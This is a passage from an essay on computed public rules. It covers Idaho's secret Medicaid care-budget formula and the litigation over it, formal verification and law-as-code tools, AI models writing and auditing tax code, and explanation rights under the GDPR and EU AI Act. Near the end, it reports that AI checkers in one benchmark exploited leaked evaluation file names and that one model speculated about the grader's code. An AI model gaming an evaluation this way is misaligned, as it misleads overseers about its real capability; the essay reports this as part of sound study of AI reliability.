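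Richard Eppink, the legal director of the civil liberties group ACLU of Idaho, heard from people whose assistance had dropped by 20 or 30 per cent, and expected the state to explain the figures. Eppink told Stanley (2017), in *Pitfalls of Artificial Intelligence Decisionmaking Highlighted In Idaho ACLU Case*, that the department replied that the formula was a trade secret. Within weeks of the lawsuit, the judge ordered the department to disclose it. The plaintiffs then spent about $50,000 on experts to examine the formula and the data behind it.

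Eppink also questioned officials under oath about how an assessor's answers became a dollar amount. Each named a colleague who would know, and the referrals eventually went in a circle. Eppink thinks the officials trusted the formula because it came from a statistician and a computer. This account comes from a lawyer for one side, but it fits well with the court's later findings about the lack of testing.

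Even with the formula, an individual cut was hard to explain. In March 2012 the department proposed a new letter with each person's spreadsheet and inventory attached, and argued that people could find the reason for a cut by comparing them with the previous year's. Judge B. Lynn Winmill tried this for a plaintiff known as K.S., whose budget had fallen from $42,887.07 to $34,218.66. The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2012) records that Winmill could not work out the reason. K.S.'s needs did not seem to have changed, but the form had changed, and some of the sums in it may have too.

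A budget could fall because a person's answers had changed or because the department had changed the dollar amounts, and the spreadsheets did not separate the two. Winmill required the letters to summarise both. The department objected that this would take two more analysts, at $131,600 a year, and perhaps a new database costing millions. A former assessor estimated that listing the changed answers and the reasons for them would take at most 30 minutes per person. Officials would have to explain changes to the formula, because assessors did not know about them.

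Winmill rejected a second version of the letter in 2014 because it listed factors that might have affected a budget without identifying the ones that had. In the same ruling, he extended a freeze on the cuts to everyone in the programme. The ACLU of Idaho welcomed this in *Injunction will restore over $16 million in assistance to adults*, saying it restored care that people had lost.

### The records behind the formula

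By 2016 the plaintiffs' lawyers had the experts' findings and the officials' testimony, and Winmill could rule on the formula itself. The department had built it from records for 2009 and 2010, starting with 3,512 and discarding about 1,300 that were plainly wrong. Many of the rest had missing payments, Medicaid numbers that matched nothing in the department's systems, or impossible values, such as a $24 million budget for one person. The department loaded 998 records into its statistical software, which could use only 733. Nobody at the department found out why at the time, but a later analysis showed that the other 265 lacked essential answers from the needs assessment.

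| Stage | Records | Share of the original 3,512 | Share of the 2,212 not discarded at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collected | 3,512 | 100% | – |
| Left after discarding plain errors | 2,212 | 63% | 100% |
| Loaded into the software | 998 | 28% | 45% |
| Used to build the formula | 733 | 21% | 33% |

The department left out 79 per cent of the original 3,512 records. The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho put the unused share at 66 per cent "of the original sample size", and people who write about the case often repeat that two thirds of the records were lost. That share is roughly right only for the 2,212 records that remained after the department excluded the first 1,300.

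The department replied that 733 records were still enough for a statistically sound result. That can be true if the missing records resemble the remaining ones, but the department's own analyst, Derrick Snow, found that they did not entirely. The region around the city of Caldwell had substantially fewer records than expected for its size, apparently because its offices had changed how they kept them. This would do little harm if care there cost the same as elsewhere for people with the same needs, but nobody could tell from a formula built mostly on other regions' records whether it did. Winmill added that so many known errors suggested there were others still undiscovered.

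The choice of outcome may have caused another problem. The records contained what Medicaid had paid for each person, so the formula was probably fitted to past spending, which may not have matched what people needed. If someone had gone without a service because no local provider offered it, the payments would understate the cost of the care they needed.

### How many budgets were too low

The department expected the formula to set some people's budgets too low. Jean Christensen, a programme manager, estimated that about 15 per cent of the 3,600 participants, or 540 people, might need more than their calculated budget. Snow's estimate was up to 10 per cent, or 360 people. The department pointed out that the average participant spent less than their budget allowed. Winmill answered that hundreds of people could still have too little.

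Both estimates were rough, because the department had never checked how many people had inadequate budgets. It had also never checked whether the formula was cutting budgets arbitrarily, and it had not recalculated the formula every year, though it knew it should. A careful review of 300 randomly chosen budgets would have measured the share that were too low to within about four percentage points.

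Before the state abolished reconsideration, a procedure in which a person reviewed the computed budget, reviewers raised 62 per cent of the budgets they reconsidered. That rate cannot be applied to all participants, because people presumably asked for a review only when they thought their budget was too low. The decision does not give the number of budgets reviewed. If it was 500 out of 3,600, to take an invented figure, reviewers would have raised 310, or 9 per cent of the total. The true share of inadequate budgets could have been higher than the reviews suggested, since some people with too little money would have been unable to ask for one. Reviewers might also have raised some budgets out of sympathy when the formula was right.

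The 62 per cent is still important evidence. Most people who got a human review ended up with more money, and the state had removed that review but kept using the formula.

### Appeals that could not change a budget

Participants who thought their budget was too low could still appeal. The first stage was an informal review by one of two programme managers, who could raise a budget only if the person's "health and safety" required it. The legislature had introduced that phrase in 2011, but neither it nor the department had defined it, so the managers relied on their own judgement. People they turned down received no reasons. The next stage was a hearing, but the hearing officer could not change a budget or approve a service, only uphold the decision or send it back to the department.

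Participants could look at the main evidence, their answers in the SIB-R booklet, but could not copy it or show it at a hearing, because a publisher owned the copyright. The assessor had copied and added up the scores by hand, and a difference of a few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars. Winmill observed that nobody could prove a mistake in the booklet when the department had banned it from the hearing.

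Most participants would have struggled with any appeal. Penny Klossner, a service coordinator, stated that most of her clients could not read the letter, and that a hearing took two to four hours, plus many more hours of preparation. About 39 per cent of participants had no legal guardian or conservator, and 859 of these did not live with a close relative. (The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho describes the 859 as 21 per cent of the people without guardians, but given the programme's size they must have been about 21 per cent of all participants.) In 2009 the department had stopped paying coordinators for advocacy. A lawyer asked Christensen how the department made sure that someone with no family, guardian or willing volunteer could appeal, and she replied, "I'm not aware that we do anything."

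### The 2016 ruling and the settlement

In March 2016 Winmill ruled that the formula was so unreliable that it arbitrarily deprived people of their benefits, violating their constitutional right to due process. But he dismissed the plaintiffs' claim that a budget limit in itself discriminated against them, and left open whether the cuts had put any of them at serious risk of ending up in an institution.

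The two sides' experts disagreed about how to repair the formula, and Winmill did not try to choose between them. Instead, the department had 90 days to submit four plans:

- to improve the formula and test it regularly;
- to define "health and safety" and list the evidence a person would need;
- to let people see the relevant parts of the SIB-R booklet and use them in an appeal;
- to find a competent helper for each person before confirming any cut.

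Winmill also rejected a third version of the letter. This version let assessors tick a box for a change they had "observed or verified", so an assessor who had relied on someone else's word did not have to say whose. In a separate agreement, which the court provisionally approved, the state accepted that participants and the public could inspect and copy its past and future budget formulas.

The lawsuit itself had delayed some repairs. Christensen testified that the department had always meant to test the formula regularly, but that lawyers had advised it to stop during the case. Exposing the formula's faults also cost far more than the experts' fees. Winmill ordered the state to pay $400,234 for the plaintiffs' legal work up to that point.

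The parties settled later that year, and Winmill approved the agreement in January 2017. The department promised to build a new budget tool and aimed to finish it in two years. Until it is ready, each person keeps the highest budget they have had since July 2011, according to the Idaho Department of Health and Welfare's *About the KW Lawsuit*. This protects people from further cuts but also preserves differences between their budgets that may no longer match their needs.

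### The secret assessment manual

The department chose a new assessment, the Supports Intensity Scale – Adult Version (SIS-A), after a working group that included the plaintiffs' lawyers compared three options. An assessor would rate 49 items from 0 to 4 for the type of support a person needed, how often, and for how long. The department would combine the resulting level of support with the person's living arrangements, look up a standard package of services in a table, and multiply the hours by the going rates. Almost all of this was open, and the proposed letter would have included every rating and the key for assigning it.

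Participants did not have access to the manual that assessors used to choose ratings. In late 2021 the plaintiffs' lawyers asked for participants to be given access. The publisher, the American Association on Intellectual and Developmental Disabilities, refused, even though it sold the manual on its website. The department then asked the court to keep the manual from participants, arguing that the letter gave them enough information.

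Magistrate Judge Candy Dale disagreed in the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2023). Only the manual contained the considerations an assessor should weigh for an item such as "interacting with community members". Without it, people could see that they had scored 2 but could not show that the assessor should have given them 3. Dale wrote that the assessment would remain "a black box for participants". The plaintiffs had asked for the manual to be released only to people whose budgets had been cut and who requested it. As an alternative to releasing it, Dale suggested that independent assessors with access to the manual could help people with their appeals.

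The publisher would not let participants see the manual under any circumstances, and had already let its contract for Idaho lapse in June 2023. The court upheld Dale's ruling in March 2024, and the department had to start again. The same question could arise elsewhere, because 20 states and the District of Columbia were using the assessment in 2023, according to the ACLU of Idaho's *Federal Court Rules Against Idaho Medicaid Program* (2023).

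### A replacement still missing in 2026

The department had by then missed a June 2022 deadline for introducing the new tool, partly because of money. Idaho had accepted extra federal funds during the pandemic, and the department decided to wait because, it said, the conditions on those funds would have forced it to run the old and new assessments side by side until 2024. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision & Order* (2025), Winmill held the department in contempt because it had made that decision alone, without looking for money to run both assessments or asking the court for more time. But Winmill called it a close call, accepted that the department had made serious efforts, and found that nobody had foreseen the dispute over the manual. After more than 13 years on the case, Winmill also remarked that federal courts are not at their best when they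 supervise the reform of a state agency.

In November 2024 the court appointed a special master, an outside expert who is helping the two sides choose another tool. ACLU of Idaho's *Medicaid holds online update on assessment tool* (2025) announced public sessions on the choice that September. In January 2026 the department was still looking for a model and described itself as "back to square one" in *Residential Habilitation Budget Reduction Option Overview* (2026), published by the Idaho Legislature. The document attributes this to a court order to find a completely different model. The 2025 ruling explains more fully that the court refused to keep the manual secret and the publisher then would not work with Idaho.

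The delay has cost care providers money. The legislature raised their pay in 2022, and some lawmakers say this was partly to go with the new tool and the services it would bring. In 2026 the legislature cut $21.8 million from that pay for the following financial year, as News From The States' *Idaho lawmakers dodged Medicaid expansion repeal* (2026) reports. One provider told lawmakers that the cuts would force some companies to close.

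### What a reader of the formula could have found

Idaho's formula was close to a points table, the kind of readable model that Rudin and others recommend. Anyone with the spreadsheet and the answers could redo the addition. A reader could see some of the formula's faults just by looking at it, including one that the litigation seems not to have addressed.

After the addition, the software compared the result with the person's budget from the year before. If the two differed by more than 25 per cent, it assigned a lower or upper amount instead. The department explained this in its proposed letter of 2012 with an invented person whose calculated budget is $40,800, with a lower amount of $24,000 and an upper amount of $57,600. The third row below is an addition to the department's three examples:

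| Last year's budget | Change to $40,800 | Budget assigned |
|---|---|---|
| $62,000 | −34% | $57,600 |
| $52,000 | −22% | $40,800 |
| $33,000 | +24% | $40,800 |
| $32,000 | +28% | $24,000 |

The person in the last row, who had $32,000 the year before, loses $8,000 even though their calculated needs have risen. Someone who had $1,000 more the year before gets $16,800 more than that person. The step was presumably meant to prevent sudden changes. The department printed the $32,000 case as a routine illustration. Winmill quoted it, without commenting on the result, in the Idaho federal district court's 2012 ruling, which was about the missing explanations.

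Finding the other main faults required examining the records and then comparing people's budgets with the care they needed, which the department never did. Reading the formula could not have revealed these faults, because it looks the same whether it was based on 733 good records or 3,512. A reader also can't tell from the figure of $8,881.87 whether it was the right amount for K.C.'s living situation.

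The formula's simplicity was also of little use while it was secret and no official felt responsible for understanding it. A government could have those problems with any kind of model. K.W. v. Armstrong shows that a formula simple enough to check can still go unchecked. It cannot show how common such failures are, because it is a single case and formulas that work well rarely end up in court.

A more complex model would probably have made the plaintiffs' task harder. Their experts could see that the constant had more than halved and that the line for mobility was gone. A neural network has no separate line for mobility, so if the department had retrained one instead, the experts would have had to discover the change by comparing the budgets both versions computed for people with and without mobility problems.

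## Using AI and formal proof to check rules people cannot follow

Under Idaho's formula, a person could lose money when their needs grew, because the software compared each budget with the previous year's. A computer could have found this fault almost at once if officials had first stated exactly that no one should lose money when their needs grow. Given such a requirement, a program can search for a case that breaks it or prove that none exists. This method also works, within limits, on rules too long for anyone to read. Officials can also ask an AI system to look for errors, which takes less preparation but gives a weaker guarantee.

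### Writing a property down and proving it

Take the property "greater need never lowers the budget". Let B(n, z) be the yearly budget of a person with recorded need n, where z stands for everything else the rule uses, such as age, living situation and last year's budget. The property is then:

for all n, n′ and z: if n′ ≥ n, then B(n′, z) ≥ B(n, z)

In other words, if two people differ only in their needs, the one with greater needs must get at least as large a budget. The formula settles two points that the English sentence leaves unclear. Because z is the same on both sides, the formula does not compare a 30-year-old with a 60-year-old. It also allows two people with slightly different needs to have the same budget.

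One pair of cases is enough to disprove the property, and anyone with a calculator can check it. Suppose someone in Idaho had a budget of $32,000 last year. If the formula puts this year's needs at $39,000, an increase of 22 per cent, the software assigns $39,000. If the person needs more care and the formula gives $40,800, an increase of 28 per cent, the software assigns only $24,000.

A proof has to cover every pair of profiles at once. Suppose a points table adds a fixed, non-negative sum for each need, and the rule caps the total at $60,000. Raising a need cannot reduce the total, and applying the same cap to two totals cannot put the larger below the smaller. This proves that raising a need never reduces the budget, and the proof is the same length for ten profiles as for a billion. It would fail for Idaho's formula at the step from total to budget, because the 25 per cent test can turn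 a larger total into a smaller budget.

For longer rules, a program called a solver can do this work. Analysts give it the rule and the opposite of the property, and it searches for values with n′ ≥ n but B(n′, z) < B(n, z). Any values it finds are a counterexample. If it shows that no such values exist, the property holds for every possible profile, including those that nobody has yet. The solver may also run out of time without settling whether the property holds.

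### What a proof leaves open

A rule that gave everybody $0 would satisfy the property. Gogani-Khiabani, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM Agentic Approach for Legal-Critical Software*, give a subtler example from US income tax. A single person with $20,000 should pay 10 per cent on the first $11,600 and 12 per cent on the rest, which comes to $2,168. A faulty program that charged 12 per cent on everything would calculate a tax of $2,400, but it would still pass a check that a higher income never means a lower tax.

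Tests can catch a program that wrongly charges a flat rate by comparing how fast the tax rises with income. One test uses incomes of $35,000, $40,525 and $48,000, where the rate should go up from 12 to 22 per cent at the middle figure. In a correct program, the extra tax is 12 per cent of the extra income between the first and second incomes, and nearly 18 per cent between the first and third. A flat-rate program fails because it gives the same percentage both times.

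Such formulas are easy to get wrong. Another formula in the same paper is meant to reject flat-rate programs, but it requires two such percentages to differ by less than 12 points. A flat tax passes because its percentages do not differ, and a solver would prove this formula as readily as a correct one.

The "need" in a care-budget proof is also only the assessor's score. If the assessor writes 2 where 3 was right, the person gets too little even though the proof still holds. Officials may also decide that the property is wrong for some people. For example, someone whose needs pass a certain level might qualify for separately funded nursing, so a lower care budget could be reasonable. Only a person who understands what the programme is for can decide whether to make that exception.

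### How large a learned model can be

A neural network is harder for a solver to check than a points table. At each place where the network sets negative totals to zero, the total is either negative or not, so 50 such places allow up to 2^50 combinations, about a million billion. Solvers avoid trying them all by ruling out large groups at once, but the worst case remains intractable.

Whether a network can be checked depends on the property to be proved as well as the network's size. By 2022, verification programs could handle some image networks with more than 100 million adjustable numbers, but each proof covered only slight changes to one picture. A proof that greater need never lowers the budget must cover every possible pair of people, and proofs that broad have generally been feasible only for much smaller networks. An agency therefore can't assume that a network is checkable because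 someone has verified a bigger one.

Building the property in from the start is often easier. If the designers forbid negative weights on every route from a person's needs to the budget, greater need cannot lower the budget, however large the network is. Singh and Castillo did the same for their points tables by banning negative points. The restriction may reduce accuracy somewhat if the true pattern includes cases where the budget falls as need rises, but an official who insists on the property has already decided to ignore those cases.

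### Law written as code

The best-tested tools work on rules that people have written as programs. *Catala* (2021) introduced a programming language of the same name for laws that calculate something, such as taxes and family benefits. These statutes tend to state a general case and then scatter exceptions over later articles. In Catala, a programmer can write each exception next to the article that creates it, so a lawyer can compare the two. The paper also proves that its method of translating Catala into ordinary code is correct. This rules out one source of error, but the programmer may still have misread the statute.

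The Dutch tax authority uses RegelSpraak, a controlled natural language, which is a restricted form of ordinary language that a computer can run. Officials can read it without learning to program. But McBride and Diver (2024), in *Research Study on Computational Law*, call human-readable code a "mirage". They also worry that code could remove the room for interpretation that natural language leaves, which is part of what allows people to contest a law.

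Even a short law can contain a conflict that its drafters missed. *CUTECat* (Goutagny, Fromherz and Monat, 2024) gives the example of a made-up income tax of 20 per cent, with a rate of 10 per cent for households earning up to $10,000 and 15 per cent for households with at least three children. The tool runs the Catala version of a law on one household, records which conditions applied, and uses a solver to find a household that would take a different path. Four households cover every path in this example. One of them has no income and three children, so both reduced rates apply and a lawyer has to decide which to use.

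They then ran CUTECat on the code for France's rental housing benefits, which is 19,655 lines long including the text of the law. In 6 hours and 37 minutes it produced 186,390 test cases and found one real conflict between rules, which affects people who share a bedroom with flatmates. Another researcher had already found it by hand while writing the code, but the authorities had thought the case unlikely and had not said which rule should apply.

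Mature code contains few known errors, so Goutagny and colleagues also planted 20 errors in a restricted version of the same program by removing or duplicating exceptions and reversing conditions. CUTECat found all 20, averaging about half a second each. This is a strong result for that kind of error, but with only 20 trials, the tool could be missing up to about 14 per cent of them. CUTECat finds households for which the program has no answer, has two answers or crashes. If a programmer typed 51 per cent instead of 15, the program would run normally, so someone would have to notice the wrong amount in a test case. At a minute each, reading all 186,390 cases would take about 3,100 hours.

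### Testing tax software without an answer key

Testers often do not know how much tax a complicated household should owe. *Metamorphic Testing and Debugging of Tax Preparation Software* (2022) avoids this problem by comparing pairs of cases, as in an outcome audit. For example, a blind person should not owe more than a sighted person whose circumstances are otherwise identical. *Technical Challenges in Maintaining Tax Prep Software with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that this method revealed that an open-source tax program's code had not been updated correctly after new legislation.

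AI systems can now write the tests as well as the software. Gogani-Khiabani and colleagues built a team of AI agents. One interprets the tax rules, others write and review the code, and another invents test cases and sends failures back for repair. The models they used date from 2024 and performed poorly on the hardest task, the tax on pension withdrawals. In the worst of ten attempts, a small model used in the team passed 45 per cent of the tests, compared with 9 and 15 per cent for two larger models used alone.

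By October 2026 the results were far better. Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026), in *Law And Order*, had AI models turn US tax forms and their instructions into a program of more than 10,000 lines, with a separate function for each box on a form. A computer ran the program on worked tax returns and compared its results with the expected figures box by box, and the AI rewrote any function that was wrong. The table shows the share of complete returns each model then got right in a separate set written by accountants. "General repair" means the AI revised the program after seeing its errors, without the box-by-box method.

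| Model | AI computes the return itself, with web search | AI writes a program in one pass | After general repair | After box-by-box repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 66% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 64% | 52.5% | 95% | 85% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 48% | 55% | 92.5% | 72.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | – | 17.5% | 37.5% | 95% |

Repair against known answers helped every model in the table, although the box-by-box method was not always the better one. Han and colleagues wrote the program in Lean, a language also used for mathematical proofs, but they tested it and did not prove it correct. They note that agreement on a finite set of returns does not show that the program is right for every taxpayer. GPT-6's perfect score covers 51 returns, and even if these were a random sample of real ones, the true error rate could be as high as about 6 per cent.

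### Provisions that call for judgement

Tax forms are unusually easy to translate because officials have already turned the statute into instructions for ordinary people. Vaguer provisions are harder to translate. *Executable Governance for AI* (2025), which describes a system that turns policy documents into machine-readable rules, acknowledges that ambiguous or context-dependent wording may produce incomplete or wrong rules.

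Vernie and Grabmair (2026), in *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, measured how much AI encodings of the same law can differ. They had nine AI models encode ten provisions of EU law, then used a solver to list every combination of facts for which two versions produced different results. Of the 304 pairs of versions that had enough in common to compare, about half produced different results in at least one case. Versions that shared more of their structure differed in their results slightly more often.

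Eight of the models split evenly on whether the EU's AI Act bans a system that sorts people by race for the police. They disagreed about an exception for law enforcement, which half applied to any police use and half only to data that the police had acquired lawfully. The European Commission and civil-society groups also read this exception differently, so the ambiguity is real. Each model saw only the provision, without the guidelines or case law that a lawyer would consult, and the models might have agreed more often with them. But people have the same difficulty. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (Bae, 2026) notes, in a survey of earlier work, that legally trained coders working on Australia's copyright act produced different programs unless they first agreed on the meaning of key terms.

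Some legal standards have no stable meaning to encode. Bae examined 7,845 decisions on whether German hospitals could perform procedures with a required minimum volume. A hospital below the minimum may still qualify unless insurers have "justified substantial doubts" about it. Over four years, the share of such hospitals that qualified rose from 34 to 64 per cent as the application of the standard changed. A program with a fixed threshold could not have followed this change.

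A personalised rule that replaces "substantial doubts" with a number still depends on judgement. Somebody exercised that judgement when they chose the objective or the past decisions to copy, and checking the code will not show whether they chose well.

### How well AI systems find errors

Sadowski and Chudziak (2026), in *Solving versus Verifying*, compared how AI models behave when they solve a tax case and when they check one. They planted contradictions in the facts, such as a couple who file both jointly and separately. The four most accurate models, when asked to calculate the tax, gave the answer to the original case without any warning 63 to 76 per cent of the time. The same models caught 75 to 83 per cent of the contradictions when asked only whether the facts were complete and consistent.

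A separate request to check for contradictions can therefore help without much loss of accuracy. When the models were made to withhold an answer whenever their own check reported a contradiction, their accuracy on sound cases fell by at most about five percentage points. But they still missed roughly one in five contradictions, even though these were easy errors in which one sentence flatly denied another. Newer models may do better. The models had already done well when a fact was missing.

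*Know Your Limits* (2026) compares AI models with a solver at deciding whether a conclusion follows from a legal text. The models often accepted conclusions that the text left open, apparently by making assumptions of their own, while the solver marked many more cases as undecided. An AI checker that fills gaps this way could easily overlook a condition missing from a care rule, because it would assume the condition was there.

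AI can also help officials by summarising a rule. Vernie and Grabmair had a model turn 148 of the disagreements into short stories about invented people and companies, which a lawyer can judge more easily than a list of true and false conditions. They did not measure how faithful the stories were, and an inaccurate explanation can be nearly useless. In Baer and colleagues' experiment with wavy curves, people whose explanations were only partly right did little better than guessing.

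These studies all test AI on legal texts, facts and code. None measures how often an AI auditor would find faults in a learned rule that has no text, such as setting too high a speed limit for drivers with one medical condition. An AI system could still propose subgroups and unusual cases for an outcome audit of such a rule, and the results would show whether the rule was faulty in those cases.

### When the checker makes the same mistake

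A second AI system adds little if it misreads the law in the same way as the one that wrote the rule. Vernie and Grabmair's method finds only disagreements, and two of their models made the same error about when a contract term counts as individually negotiated. Writing the second version in a different language does not solve this either. *Time as Structure* (2026) describes a system that extracts dates and deadlines from legal documents, has an AI translate them into Catala, and recalculates them. If the system extracts a date incorrectly, both versions contain the same wrong date, so they match. The check did catch one misread time limit, which came from a scanning error, but only 19 of the 45 documents produced anything that appeared in both versions.

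Neither study gives a rate for shared mistakes, but Bae's figures can be used to estimate one. Bae wrote a program to decide whether Korean companies counted as small or medium-sized, and had AI models write programs for the same task. Bae then compared all the programs' results with what 1,677 listed companies had reported about themselves in 10,901 annual filings. When given exactly the right provisions, Gemini 3.8 Flash's programs agreed with Bae's in 98.9 per cent of cases, but with the companies' reports in only 89.0 per cent. Bae's program matched the reports in 89.1 per cent.

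Since each answer is yes or no, these figures imply that when Bae's program contradicted a company's report, the AI's program contradicted it too about 95 per cent of the time. Anyone using one program to check the other would have thought both nearly perfect. Many of the shared errors probably came from missing facts, such as who owned a company, and some of the companies' reports may have been wrong. But a checker with the same incomplete data as the rule's author will miss the errors caused by those gaps, however well it reasons.

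An AI checker can also learn the expected answer. Bae discarded an early round of results after the names of evaluation files appeared in 33 of 78 logs. In that round, a model meant to work without the legal text gave the correct revenue limit every time, compared with 60 per cent of the time once Bae isolated it. In a later run on the German hospital rules, one model's notes included guesses about what the benchmark author's code might look like.

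An agency could test its checker by planting errors, as Goutagny and colleagues did, but the result may be too optimistic. Suppose an AI system gets 50 provisions wrong, and a second system catches 80 per cent of planted errors. The agency would expect 10 mistakes to remain. If both systems misread 25 of those provisions in the same way, the second will miss all 25 and 5 of the others, leaving 30. Using a model from a different company may reduce the number of shared errors. Giving the checker evidence that the first system did not have, such as payment records, complaints or official interpretations, would probably be more useful.

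### Günther's regress

Klaus Günther (2026), a legal philosopher in Frankfurt, points out in *Perfect Lawmaking and Perfect Legal Compliance* that AI, unlike a steam engine, could regulate its own use. If governments use AI to make laws and secure compliance with them, the laws meant to control AI will themselves depend on AI. That AI will need regulating too, "and so on ad infinitum". By the same argument, an AI system that checks a personalised rule needs a checker of its own, which needs another.

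The usual reply is that checking can be easier than producing, so each checker can be simpler than the last until a person can do the checking. This is true of counterexamples. An AI system might search a billion pairs of people to find one in which the person with greater needs gets the smaller budget, but an official can confirm the result with two calculations, without trusting the search.

Formal proofs are also easier to check than to find. An AI system may take days to find a proof that a rule has some property, but a small program can check each step mechanically, and experts can inspect that program once and use it for every later proof. If the AI made a mistake, its proof would fail the check. The need to check each checker therefore ends after one or two stages.

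When an AI system reports that it has found no errors, the report contains nothing to confirm, so an official who doubts it has to repeat the search. There is also no mechanical way to check that a formula expresses what the legislature meant. Someone has to compare "B(n′, z) ≥ B(n, z)" with the purpose of the care programme, and a second AI system's opinion would be open to the same doubt as the first's.

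An official can still read that formula, even if the rule it describes has a million conditions. A list of twenty such properties, with a proof of each, would be far easier to review than the rule. But the list has to be complete enough to be useful, and an AI system that helped write the rule may leave the same requirement out of both the rule and the list. Officials should therefore write the list themselves, ideally with people who live under the rule, before they see what any system suggests.

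Günther's objection would apply even to a perfectly reliable checker. He argues that people who only follow computed instructions may lose the habit of judging what they ought to do, and with it the ability to criticise the law. He accepts that this is a matter of degree, and has little objection to a device that stops a drunk driver from starting the car. But the remedy for the regress depends on officials and citizens who can still recognise a bad requirement, and they will get less practice if machines do most of the checking.

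## Giving reasons and reviewing one person's rule

Audits and proofs help officials judge how a rule works across many people, but they don't help a driver find out why her limit is 79 km/h when her neighbour's is 100, or get it changed if it is wrong. To challenge it, she needs the data the program used about her, the result it gave, an explanation of what would have changed that result, and an official with the power to change her limit.

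Even the rule that applied can be hard to establish. If a speed limit changes every few minutes, a driver fined on Friday for speeding on Tuesday can't check the fine unless the system saved the limit shown on her dashboard at that moment, the facts behind it and the version of the model. Whether the reviewing official can change the result matters just as much. Hearing officers in Idaho could not change a care budget, however good the participant's case was.

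### How explanations can mislead

Suppose a rule gives a reduced limit of 79 km/h to any driver with 5 points or more, and 100 to everyone else. Marta, a nurse who works nights, has 9 points: 4 for a recent crash, 3 for regular night driving and 2 for worn tyres. The crash record is a mistake, because the previous owner of her car had the crash. An agency could explain her limit in three ways:

| Explanation | What Marta reads | How it misleads her |
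|---|---|---|
| List of main factors | "Recent crash, night driving, worn tyres" | She spends months getting the crash removed, but still has 5 points and a limit of 79 |
| What would have changed the result | "With new tyres and no night driving, your limit would be 100" | She thinks she must give up night shifts, but without the false crash, new tyres alone would be enough |
| Full formula | The points for every trait, and the cut-off | She adds 4, 3 and 2, gets 9, and concludes that the limit is right |

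Each of these explanations describes the rule accurately. The list leaves out the amounts and the cut-off, so Marta cannot tell how much difference the biggest factor makes. The "what would have changed it" explanation assumes her recorded data is correct. It also shows only one of several possible changes, and the agency chooses which one. The formula lets her check the arithmetic but not the crash record, and it does not explain why night driving should count 3 points against a driver.

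The most useful explanation for Marta would list the recorded facts and the source of each, followed by the points table. If the model is opaque, the agency can replace the table with a list of several changes that would have altered the result, including corrections to facts she can check. She could confirm each one by having the agency rerun the model with the changed fact. The agency should not promise that no smaller change would have been enough, because proving this can be intractable for a neural network.

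Retraining the model can also make advice out of date. Marta might get the crash removed and buy new tyres, and then find that the retrained model still gives her 79. An agency that tells people how to get a better result should date the advice and ideally honour it for a stated period.

### The Dun & Bradstreet ruling

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, people can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted this phrase in February 2025, in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth 10 euros a month because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment rated her a poor credit risk. When she asked why, Dun & Bradstreet gave her a score that suggested very good credit, and said it had weighted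 certain social and demographic data equally.

An expert appointed by a Vienna court thought she should get much more: her data, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. So that she could check this information, the expert also wanted Dun & Bradstreet to list scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

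The EU court instead held that a company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, clearly enough for the person to understand which of their data it used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this duty, because neither is concise and intelligible. But a company cannot refuse to explain because its system is complex. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer to what extent different data would have changed the result.

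Marta's case shows the risk in that suggestion, because an explanation of this kind can be true without revealing that a record is false. The court partly addressed this risk by pointing out that people have a separate right to see their data and check that they are correct. Someone who wants to challenge a computed rule should therefore ask for both the data and the explanation. The court also held that Dun & Bradstreet had to explain any difference between the score it showed the customer and the one that lost her the contract.

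Companies often refuse to explain their models by claiming trade secrets. Under the ruling, a company that makes this claim has to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. An Austrian law generally ruled out access whenever it would endanger a trade secret, and the court held that EU law does not allow such a blanket exclusion.

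The ruling covers decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects. *Case C-634/21 OQ v. Land Hessen (CJEU)*, a commentary on an earlier dispute over scores from the German credit agency SCHUFA, describes the related question of whether a score counts as an automated decision if the lender relies on it heavily. The court decided in 2023 that it does. An agency that tried to avoid the ruling by having officials approve each result would probably face the same argument if they almost always accepted it.

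The GDPR expressly guarantees human intervention only when an automated decision rests on a contract or on the person's consent. When a statute authorises the decision, as with a personalised rule, the statute itself has to provide suitable safeguards. Lawmakers who create a personalised rule should therefore write a right to human review into it.

### Article 86 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation when an organisation uses AI to reach a decision, even if a person makes the final choice. The European Commission's *Article 86*, the official online text as of July 2026, covers decisions based on most of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III. A person can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and they consider that it harms their health,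 safety or fundamental rights. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it, so someone who has such a right under the GDPR must use that one.

Annex III includes systems that public authorities use to grant or reduce essential benefits, so a computed care budget like Idaho's would probably fall under Article 86. A personal speed limit might not, because Article 86 excludes point 2 of the annex, which covers safety components used in managing road traffic. Drivers might then have to rely on the GDPR, even though speed limits are the standard example of personalised law.

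Article 86 of the AI Act has formally applied since 2 August 2026, the start date given in Sozialministerium's *Enlightenment 4.0 Consumer manual* (2025), a guide on an Austrian ministry's website. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed parts of the Act but left Article 86 unchanged. A law firm's note, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), confirms that the Act's remaining provisions began to apply on 2 August unless the new regulation had postponed them.

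The right to an explanation in Article 86 of the AI Act may have little effect before December 2027. It covers only decisions that come from a high-risk system, and the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk begin to apply only on 2 December 2027, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. An agency could argue that no system legally counts as high-risk until then. Someone seeking an explanation could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, which already exists.

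Older systems may have even longer to comply. The Act will generally cover a high-risk system that was in use before December 2027 only if its design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. An agency that launched a care-budget program in mid-2027 might therefore not owe anyone an explanation under Article 86 until 2030. People may also disagree about whether retraining a model every week changes its design.

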